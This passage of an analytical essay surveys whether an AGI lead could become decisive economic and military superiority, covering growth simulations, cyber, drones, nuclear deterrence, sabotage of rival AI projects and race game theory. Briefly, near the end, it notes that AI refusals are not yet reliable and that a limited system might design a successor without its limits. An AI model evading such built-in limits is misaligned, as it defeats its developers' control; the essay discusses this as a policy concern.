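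Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between technology and use drove 2 by itself. Sytsma's shorter account of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to a 100-fold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions produced that gap in about three years.

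### Why half the runs is not a 50 percent chance

Just over half of all runs reached a 100-fold gap, but that figure depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, and every positive value makes the lead widen, given the ranges used for the other parameters. The lead widened in roughly 79 percent of runs, and about 62 of those percentage points result from where the λx range begins and ends.

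Separating the two kinds of run is more informative. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5 percent. A reader who gives an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20 percent. The 5 percent figure would be lower for anyone who thinks high values of β and ρ are unlikely.

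The top of the range for λx is uncertain too. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. On these assumptions, the leader's technology improves by about 0.53 a year more than the follower's, in logarithms. But the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so at a 100-fold technology gap the leader pulls away more than four times as fast as the 0.53 figure implies. At small gaps, it pulls away more slowly than that figure implies.

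Sytsma tested some of his choices. Lowering the threshold from a 100-fold gap to a 50-fold one raises the share of runs that reach it by about one percentage point, and assuming a much lower capital share changes the result by less than one point. The result therefore depends little on either choice, but these tests don't make the range for λx any more certain.

### What a follower could do about it

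Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. He tried two policies, each in a weak, medium and strong version.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's research and its supply of hardware. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses tools such as technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts ρ by 20 percent and β by 10 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

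| Policy | Strength | Avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Avoided, without one | Average delay, with an explosion | Average delay, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% | 0.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% | 0.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% | 0.0 years | 0.4 years |
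| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% | 0.0 years | 0.8 years |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.1 years | 1.3 years |

"Avoided" means that the gap stayed below 100-fold until year 20, and the delays cover only the runs in which it reached 100-fold. The figures for the case without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma models it as a small effect. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, so a value of 0.3 becomes 0.24 and the technology gap continues to reinforce itself. A policy that halved the leader's research speed might do much better, if any follower could carry it out. The follower would need to control something the leader can't replace, such as minerals or factories, but at present the leader controls most of the advanced chips.

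Acting early helps most when there is an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial avoids a 100-fold gap in about 25 percent of runs if the follower acts early, and in 11.5 percent if it waits until the income gap is fivefold. Without an explosion, the success of strong denial depends little on timing across the earlier starting points, so the *Decisive Economic Advantage* post is too broad when it describes early, weak action as better than late, strong action for both policies and all mechanisms. A follower that acts early also has less evidence that the gap is widening by itself, so it may enter a confrontation it didn't need.

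### Assumptions that favour each side

The assumption that AI can fully replace human labour generally favours divergence. As long as people do much of the work, extra AI adds less to total labour, and every loop that runs through deployment is weaker. This weakening disappears once AI does most of the work. Sytsma modelled imperfect replacement and found that it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage.

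The lack of any ceiling favours divergence even more. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind, since they have more to copy. The gap would then settle at a very large but finite size. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion from the leader. In that model, the follower's catch-up time depends on diffusion, and the leader stays ahead only by keeping up its speed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives another reason a gap could shrink. If performance on a task has an upper limit, the best model approaches it first and gains little from further improvement, while cheaper models keep getting closer.

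Other modelling choices favour convergence. The ranges for λz and λh are entirely negative, so gaps in deployment and hardware always tend to close unless something else widens them. However, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over the past two centuries poor countries began adopting new technologies sooner after rich ones did, but the gap in how intensively they used those technologies grew. Rich and poor countries differ more than the United States and China do, but the finding shows that a country can obtain a technology and still fall further behind in using it.

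Sytsma also leaves out any direct effect of hardware on research. In the model, chips improve AI only indirectly, by letting the economy use more of it. In practice, laboratories also need chips for experiments, so a leader with more chips could pull ahead in technology as well as in deployment.

The model leaves out alliances and trade in goods or AI services, as does the growth equation in Davidson's Forethought essay. Including them could shift the result either way. The model also assumes that both blocs save the same share of their income, so the follower can't catch up by consuming less and investing more, though a government determined not to lose might well do that.

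In this model, as in Sytsma's earlier simulations, all AI is safe and obedient. A leader that had to slow down to keep control of its systems could lose its lead whatever the values of β and μ.

Sytsma recommends that governments track how fast the use of AI spreads, how much income goes into hardware, and how much models learn from being used. Hardware spending is the easiest to follow. Learning from use, β in the model, is the least visible because the companies that run the models hold most of the data. It is also one of the two parameters for which Sytsma found no precedent.

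## From a technical lead to military superiority

Sytsma's model covers income but not military power, and rich countries sometimes lose wars. For a lead in AGI to become a military lead, the AI has to produce something the leader's armed forces can use, and those forces then have to learn to use it. CSET divides a military revolution into four parts: technological change, the evolution of military systems, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. AGI would speed up technological change most directly. The other three also depend on factories, training and officers who may prefer the methods they know.

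### Four routes and their slowest steps

Supporters of the claim rely most on faster weapons research. AI designs a weapon and tries it in simulation, then engineers build and test prototypes, factories produce it, and troops train with it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes how much AI has already sped up the early steps. One AI weather model reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. Another system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. AI should help most with problems whose solutions take little time or money to check, because a laboratory can then try thousands that fail for each one that works.

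The later steps are much slower. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. For large weapons, the slowest step is building and testing, and AI has done little to shorten it so far. Small drones should take much less time. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that a country with such a breakthrough would try to hide it.

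Cyber operations need no weapons factory. AI finds a flaw in a rival's software, writes code to exploit it, gains access and stays hidden until the attack. Gaining and keeping access to the most important networks is probably the slowest step. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers cyber the field where AGI is most likely to far outperform people, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled Ukrainian society. He adds that AGI would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. However, the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed such a gap to reach computers at an Iranian nuclear plant.

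A cyber weapon also makes a poor threat. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret. A state that proves it can shut down a rival's radar gives the rival a reason to find the flaw and fix it. Unless the state has many other attacks in reserve, it can strike only by surprise.

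The best public evidence on AI's technical skill at hacking comes from simulated attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute used in 2026 to compare open and closed models. Any military would want an AI that could run attacks like those cheaply and in many copies. But nobody defends the simulated networks, so the tests can't show whether defenders would notice an intruder and shut it out. The 32-step attack also has a known route to the end, which a real network may lack. Completing it is weak evidence of how long a real army would be out of action, or whether it could fight on with backup radios and paper maps. The tests may also understate the danger, since real attackers can bribe employees and spend months on one target.

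Mass production of autonomous weapons turns on numbers as well as quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous jets, although each jet can destroy nine drones for every jet lost. The figures fit a rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

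*Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000*

*Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500*

The drones win with about 300 left. Under this rule, a side with twice as many aircraft can match an enemy whose aircraft are four times as good. If the aircraft met one at a time, numbers would no longer be squared, and the jets would win with a total strength of 2,700 to the drones' 950. The value of a swarm therefore depends on whether it can concentrate its fire, and better AI on either side could affect that.

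Under the square rule, a leader with the best AI and few factories could lose to a follower with adequate AI and many factories. The slowest step is building those factories and their supply of parts, but an existing industrial base can switch to weapons quickly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was making 30,000 a year four years later. The RAND report behind the drone example, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. That would be a big change for armed forces built around small numbers of very expensive weapons.

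Better planning and intelligence would need the least new equipment. AI would combine satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports to work out what the enemy was doing, then propose a plan. Commanders would have to trust the plan enough to carry it out, and gaining that trust may be the slowest step, because they can't easily check a plan that depends on patterns no human analyst can see.

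There may also be no plan that reliably wins. Suppose an attacker can go north or south, and the defender can hold only one route and picks it by tossing a coin. The attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent it is, unless it finds out how the coin landed. Weisiger makes the same point with Germany's conquest of France in 1940. If French and British generals had recognised the main attack sooner, they could have cut off the German army. AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed. Weisiger also expects the first military AGI to have blind spots that enemies would learn to exploit.

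### Decades of progress in a few years

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons day and night. He thinks they would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, and a couple of years later to stealth and precision weapons. Robot factories would produce the new weapons in enormous numbers. Aschenbrenner grants that "many frictions" could slow this down, but says a decisive advantage wouldn't require godlike technology.

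A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the two sides in the Gulf War. A six-month lead equals only five years. For a six-month lead to equal 25 years, progress would have to run at 50 times the normal pace.

Those years of progress also have to reach the armed forces. If AI makes research ten times faster but only doubles the speed of production and training, a leader two years ahead gains 20 years' worth of designs but perhaps only four years' worth of change in its forces. For leads of only a few months, Aschenbrenner relies on capabilities that might not need wide deployment, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's military or small drone swarms that threaten its leaders. That version of the argument depends on cyber weapons working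 on real military networks at the first attempt.

The size of the gap matters because a slightly better AI may be worth little in war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but could not dominate one at level 29. Aschenbrenner's example from 1991 is therefore evidence about what a very large gap can do.

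### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. By Aschenbrenner's account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want to outnumber dug-in defenders by three to five times. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Estimates of the Iraqi dead remain very uncertain, but nobody disputes that the coalition's losses were far smaller.

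Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's victory in the Gulf War to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, sensors, tank sights, fighters and reconnaissance. But the 100-hour ground war came after more than five weeks of bombing, and the coalition had spent months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia without serious interference. The open desert also helped the coalition, because tank crews with good sights could see a long way and the Iraqis had little cover from aircraft.

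The best-known challenge to the technological explanation is *Victory Misunderstood*, a 1996 article by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. He pointed out that US Marines whose older tanks lacked much of the new equipment also won with very light losses. Iraqi units made serious mistakes. Many piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions without stopping a modern tank round, and some posted no troops far enough forward to give warning. When Biddle removed such mistakes from computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their technology. He concluded that advanced technology and a large gap in skill together produced the extreme result, because the technology let skilled crews exploit every error.

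Historians can't divide the credit into percentages if each factor multiplied the effect of the other. But Biddle's account still shows that a 25-year lead in equipment is a poor predictor of a 100-hour victory. It also weakens the comparison with a contest between the United States and China, because a competent follower would disperse its forces, hide them and learn from the leader's earlier wars. His argument doesn't show that a leader with AGI would fail, since AGI could also widen the gap in skill by training crews in realistic simulations or replacing them.

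Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had a limited aim. It freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another 12 years.

### Electricity, radio and slow armies

Ding and Dafoe make the longest historical argument that a technical lead would not quickly become military superiority. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into nearly everything and depends on many other inventions to be useful. Most writing on military innovation covers narrower technologies, such as aircraft carriers. Ding and Dafoe studied electricity and found that its military effects were broad but slow to arrive.

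The first practical industrial dynamo appeared in the 1870s, but electricity had its full effect on manufacturing productivity only in the 1920s, after factories had changed their layout and given each machine its own motor. Armed forces adopted new technology at a similar pace. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless telegraphs by 1900 and had a patchy global network by 1914. The German air force got a complete set of radio equipment only in 1938. Radar also goes back to Hertz's discoveries, and it became important half a century later, in the Second World War.

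Personnel problems caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw a threat to their authority at sea. Armed forces also lacked electricians, and those they trained often left for better civilian jobs.

AGI might avoid part of that delay. It would supply engineers in any number, who wouldn't leave for civilian jobs, and it could also help design the complementary inventions. The officers' resistance would remain, though a government that expected a war might overrule it, much as the First World War finally pushed the US Navy to adopt radio. Ding and Dafoe's dates are therefore better evidence of which steps are slow than of how long they would take with AGI.

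A follower may fail to catch up even if the leader is slow to turn its technical lead into military power. Ding and Dafoe argue against the common view that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and level the military balance. Russia pioneered electronic jamming in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that didn't require a whole electrical industry. This suggests that general backwardness wasn't the main cause of Russia's weakness in military electronics. On this theory, AGI would favour the country with the strongest AI industry for decades but would not give it a sudden victory.

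Weisiger's objection applies even to weapons that arrive quickly. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has brought new jamming systems and cheap netting to stop them. Any weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, and no equipment survives long in combat between advanced armies. An army using AGI would need constant replacements, so a shortage of drones and vehicles could hold it back more than any limit on its intelligence. Weisiger also thinks AI would strengthen well-supplied defenders by making their positions more dangerous to approach. He accepts that a modern army could crush one unprepared for modern war, but expects AGI to bring much smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks it.

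Weisiger's examples come from a war in which both sides have similar technology and time to adapt. If the follower's engineers worked much more slowly than the leader's, its countermeasures, like its copies of the leader's weapons, would arrive after the leader had replaced those weapons. His argument is strongest if the leader has clever AI but ordinary factories, and weaker if it has the robot economy Aschenbrenner describes, which could also replace its losses.

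CNAS's warning that AGI may not convert into power at a reasonable cost also applies to individual weapons. A drone that costs more than the truck it destroys is a poor bargain, at least for a country that can't afford many. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* says AGI could produce strategic surprise only if militaries integrate its applications into their capabilities. It predicts that the most acute effects will come through information, including easier access to knowledge about dangerous weapons.

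The leading country might win a war and still be unable to install the government it wants, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger suspects AGI would make this harder, because people who assume every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may resist more stubbornly.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

None of this may matter if the follower can destroy the leader's cities. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, underground silos and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also move missiles by truck.

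In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike, disable the command systems that order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles. It would probably need to combine these methods, because each one leaves gaps.

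Submarines are the hardest targets. Oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and designers make submarines so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

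Mobile launchers are more exposed, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them. Defenders can respond with netting, decoys, faster trucks and better timing, none of which requires advanced AI. The attacker would also have to track every launcher long enough to hit it.

Nuclear command systems have a lot of redundancy. America's has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat to these systems, though it might only delay a response.

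The attacker would have to destroy every hidden weapon, so even a high chance of destroying each one can leave a low chance of destroying them all. The table shows the chance of destroying them all if each attempt is independent.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
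| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a new detection method might find all the submarines and a single countermeasure might hide them all. That raises both the chance of complete success and the chance that the whole fleet survives. Missile defence could make up for a few misses, but if one surviving submarine launched 200 warheads, a system that stopped 95 percent would let ten through. Aschenbrenner cites the interception of 99 percent of some 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel as a sign of what defences can do. At that rate about three missiles would get through, which is tolerable if they carry ordinary explosives but not if they carry nuclear warheads.

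The leading country therefore has to weigh the gain from disarming its rival against even a small chance of losing several cities. It also can't rehearse the attack, because firing at a few submarines or testing malware on the rival's command network could start a war. A simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the rival's secret systems. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

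### Could AGI change that?

The most detailed recent argument that a technical lead could bring military superiority is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible and that deterrence has lasted because doing them all costs too much. With cheap AI engineers, the leading country could build fleets of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors at the same time. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, which would kill fewer people, and Pimpale thinks this would weaken the taboo.

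His main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. The defence would win if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the rival could still add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors.

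Pimpale's own evidence doesn't easily support even a tenfold cut in costs. At two rocket companies he examined, making and launching products took 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research and administration took the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require reducing the remaining costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Some of those remaining costs are for engineers' work, and suppliers' prices also include research, so a bigger fall is possible. Pimpale's forecast doesn't require better robots, but without them companies would still have to pay the technicians who weld and assemble the products.

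A much richer leader might not need a favourable cost ratio. If its economy were ten times the size of its rival's, it could spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spent and still use the same share of its economy. Davidson's growth model and Sytsma's simulations matter more for deterrence than the price of an interceptor, because they bear on whether a leader could outspend its rival by that much.

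Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because rivals would respond at every step. Missile defences take years to build, and rivals would see much of the construction. They cite Tom Stefanick, who thinks ballistic missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. But Winter-Levy notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was, for a time, quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. Although the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the United States never came close to being able to disarm it in a first strike. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for rivals to respond, "could really change the calculus".

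Weisiger is more confident, and says it is almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. He assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to change those conditions, so the two disagree more about physics and the speed of countermeasures than about how leaders reason.

A follower can deploy some countermeasures, such as nets and decoys, in months, but replacing a submarine fleet takes decades. Generous and colleagues worry that the United States couldn't modify its deterrent fast enough if AI sped up a rival's research. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

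Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think nuclear arsenals may prove quite resistant, partly because the weapons are old technology that isn't connected to networks and so can't be hacked directly. A frightened state could also take extreme measures, such as letting more officers authorise a launch, installing a system that retaliates automatically, or threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and risk a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against that last threat. Each of these measures would also make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion more likely, so a leading country that came close to being able to disarm its rival could end up less safe than before.

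Nuclear deterrence is also limited to what a state would plausibly risk destruction to protect, such as its territory and the survival of its government. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with AGI could win wars over third countries without threatening its rival's core interests. If China got AGI first and American deterrence still worked, the United States could defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

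## Whether rivals would act first and whether the leader would keep control

If a country needs two years to turn AGI into military superiority, its rivals can still hurt it during that time. Rivals that expect to end up permanently subordinate have good reason to act before the two years are up, and doing so could prevent the country from gaining a decisive lead.

### Why a follower might move early

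A follower has several options short of war. It could hack the leader's laboratories, cut off minerals or machine parts that the leader can't easily replace, or join a coalition of countries that also expect to fall behind. If the follower were China, it could blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Sytsma's simulations suggest that if an intelligence explosion is driving the lead, economic pressure works best when applied early. The same is probably true of sabotage, since the leader's defences would improve along with its AI.

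In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would risk its own cities by attacking to stop research that might look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again, especially if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

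The follower also has to believe that attacking would help. Suppose it rates the harm of permanent subordination at 100 and thinks subordination is 30 percent likely. If sabotage would cut that chance to 20 percent, it would reduce the expected harm by 10. But if sabotage also brings a 5 percent chance of a war that would do 300 in harm, it adds 15, so the follower does better to wait. If the follower instead thinks subordination is 80 percent likely and sabotage would cut that to 50 percent, sabotage reduces the expected harm by 30, and with the same risk of war the follower attacks. These estimates could be badly wrong, and a government could start a war over a lead that would never have become decisive.

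Some American analysts already want Washington to plan for the possibility that China will take the lead in AGI. CNAS recommends simulating a crisis so that officials can work out when and how they might try to halt a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state bidding for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this should deter it. Rivals would begin by spying. They could then quietly spoil training runs through cyberattacks, attack data centres or their power supply more openly, and finally bomb them. To keep the arrangement stable, states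 would make clear which actions they would respond to, build data centres away from cities and accept some form of inspection.

Detection is harder than in the nuclear case, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise. A software intelligence explosion could also take place in existing data centres, so satellite images would show nothing new. A rival that took three months to notice it and three more to decide how to respond could find the leader already far ahead.

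States would also have to decide what counts as a bid for monopoly. The share of Anthropic's AI research done by Claude rose quickly in 2026 without crossing any obvious threshold. If states set the threshold low, they would be sabotaging ordinary companies, but if they set it high, they might act too late. A leader could also stay just below a threshold it knew about.

Even successful sabotage may only delay the leader, because it can keep copies of its models and code elsewhere. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by two months, it is still four months ahead. The follower would have to keep attacking, and each attack could show the leader another weakness to fix.

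Bombing would do more lasting damage, but it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Cyberattacks could escalate too, because an attack on a data centre's electricity might also black out a military base, and the victim might think a larger war was starting. A follower that finds these risks unacceptable can't make a very convincing threat.

Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion and Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low end. The objections make it doubtful that the threat of sabotage would reliably stop a country from seeking superintelligence. A follower might still try covert sabotage, because even a short delay could help it.

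### Why both countries might race at a loss

If the leader's AI might cause a catastrophe for everyone, it seems that both countries should slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of two identical countries to argue that they might not. The first to deploy AGI is the leader, and these are the payoffs:

*Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D*

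- V is the value of a safe AGI, and S is the follower's share of it.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country.
- I is the leader's investment.

Suppose an AGI costs 10 to build, has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and is worth 25 to the leader if it is safe. If it isn't, the catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by 200. The follower gets no share of the benefits. The leader's expected payoff is then −7.5 and the follower's is −20. Both countries would prefer to have no AGI, which would leave them at zero. But the model's only options are leading and following, so each country would rather deploy, with an expected loss of 7.5, than follow, with an expected loss of 20.

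A country prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and racing starts when V exceeds

*I / ((1 − 2S)π)*

The leader breaks even only when V reaches

*(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)*

Between these two values, countries race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The table keeps investment at 10 and the chance of safety at 90 percent.

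| Follower's share | Value at which racing starts | Value at which the leader breaks even, if a catastrophe costs 200 | The same, if it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 33 | 233 |
| 25% | 22 | 44 | 311 |
| 40% | 56 | 56 | 389 |

A worse catastrophe doesn't change when racing starts, whatever share of the benefits the follower gets, so that result holds even if second place has some value. The follower's share does affect whether rivals race at a loss, in what is called the suicide region. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 200, that region disappears when the follower can expect 40 percent of the benefits. If the harm is set at 2,000, the follower must expect about 49 percent for the region to disappear.

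Tan assumes that the leader would dominate the follower completely, so second place is worth almost nothing. A follower that could trade, copy the technology and keep a working nuclear deterrent might do much better. But unless the follower could expect nearly half of the benefits, both countries would still race at a loss under some conditions if the catastrophe were severe enough.

The result also assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy with the same risk of catastrophe. If a country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to hurry. If that loss is 200 and the country thinks its AI is 10 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe, leading is worth an extra 20. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". By the same logic, a country that trusted its rival to be more careful would have a reason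 to hold back.

Restraint looks more feasible in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report that starts before either country has chosen to race. The leader gets A and the follower gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. A country that keeps to a normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Mutual restraint is stable if

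*(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c*

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, so mutual restraint is stable when the cost of acceleration is above 16. If second place is worth 60 instead of 20, a cost above 8 is enough. The cost matters here because the countries can avoid it by both holding back. But each still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to, so they need a way to check on each other.

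### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

A leader could reduce the pressure to race by promising to share the benefits of AGI or to leave its rivals alone. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince other countries that it would never "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a penalty for breaking the promise that is large enough to matter now might look trivial to a country that AGI had made far richer and stronger. Another is that the people in power may change, or their aims may change once they can dominate others.

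A leader can't reassure its rivals just by spending money, because an aggressive leader would spend it too. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 200 to a peaceful leader. An aggressive leader gets the same benefit and hopes to gain another 1,000 by dominating its rivals later, so if the peaceful leader would pay 100 to reassure them, the aggressive one would too. A deposit of 1,500 that the leader loses only if it breaks its promise not to dominate them would work better, because an aggressive leader would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest call this kind of signal promising but speculative. Someone would have to hold the deposit, and a leader strong enough to dominate the world might be able to take it back.

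The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible, by building AI that can't help with it or always refuses to. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems have these limits and that no secret systems lack them. Even a limited system could help produce ordinary inventions with military uses, or design a successor without the limits. A system built to preserve its limits in every later generation might also be hard to correct if its developers had made a mistake.

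But the promise may not need to be fully convincing. Rivals would be unsure whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States was about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. If they gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 12 percent. A promise that halved only the last probability would lower the total to about 6 percent, which might be enough to prevent an attack. If rivals also expected to catch up within a few years, the promise would have to last only until then.

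For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest conducting regular diplomacy and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that define how American AI should behave. They think no single measure would be enough. American promises of restraint would be least credible when a decisive American advantage looked certain, which is also when rivals would be most afraid.

### Surviving the transition

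In a paper published in April, the RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue for an "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race (RAND, 2026). They compare the race to taking a boat down unmapped rapids, where the crew can't choose the speed of the water and has to keep the boat upright. They expect AI to develop unevenly, so the transition could last much longer than some people imagine.

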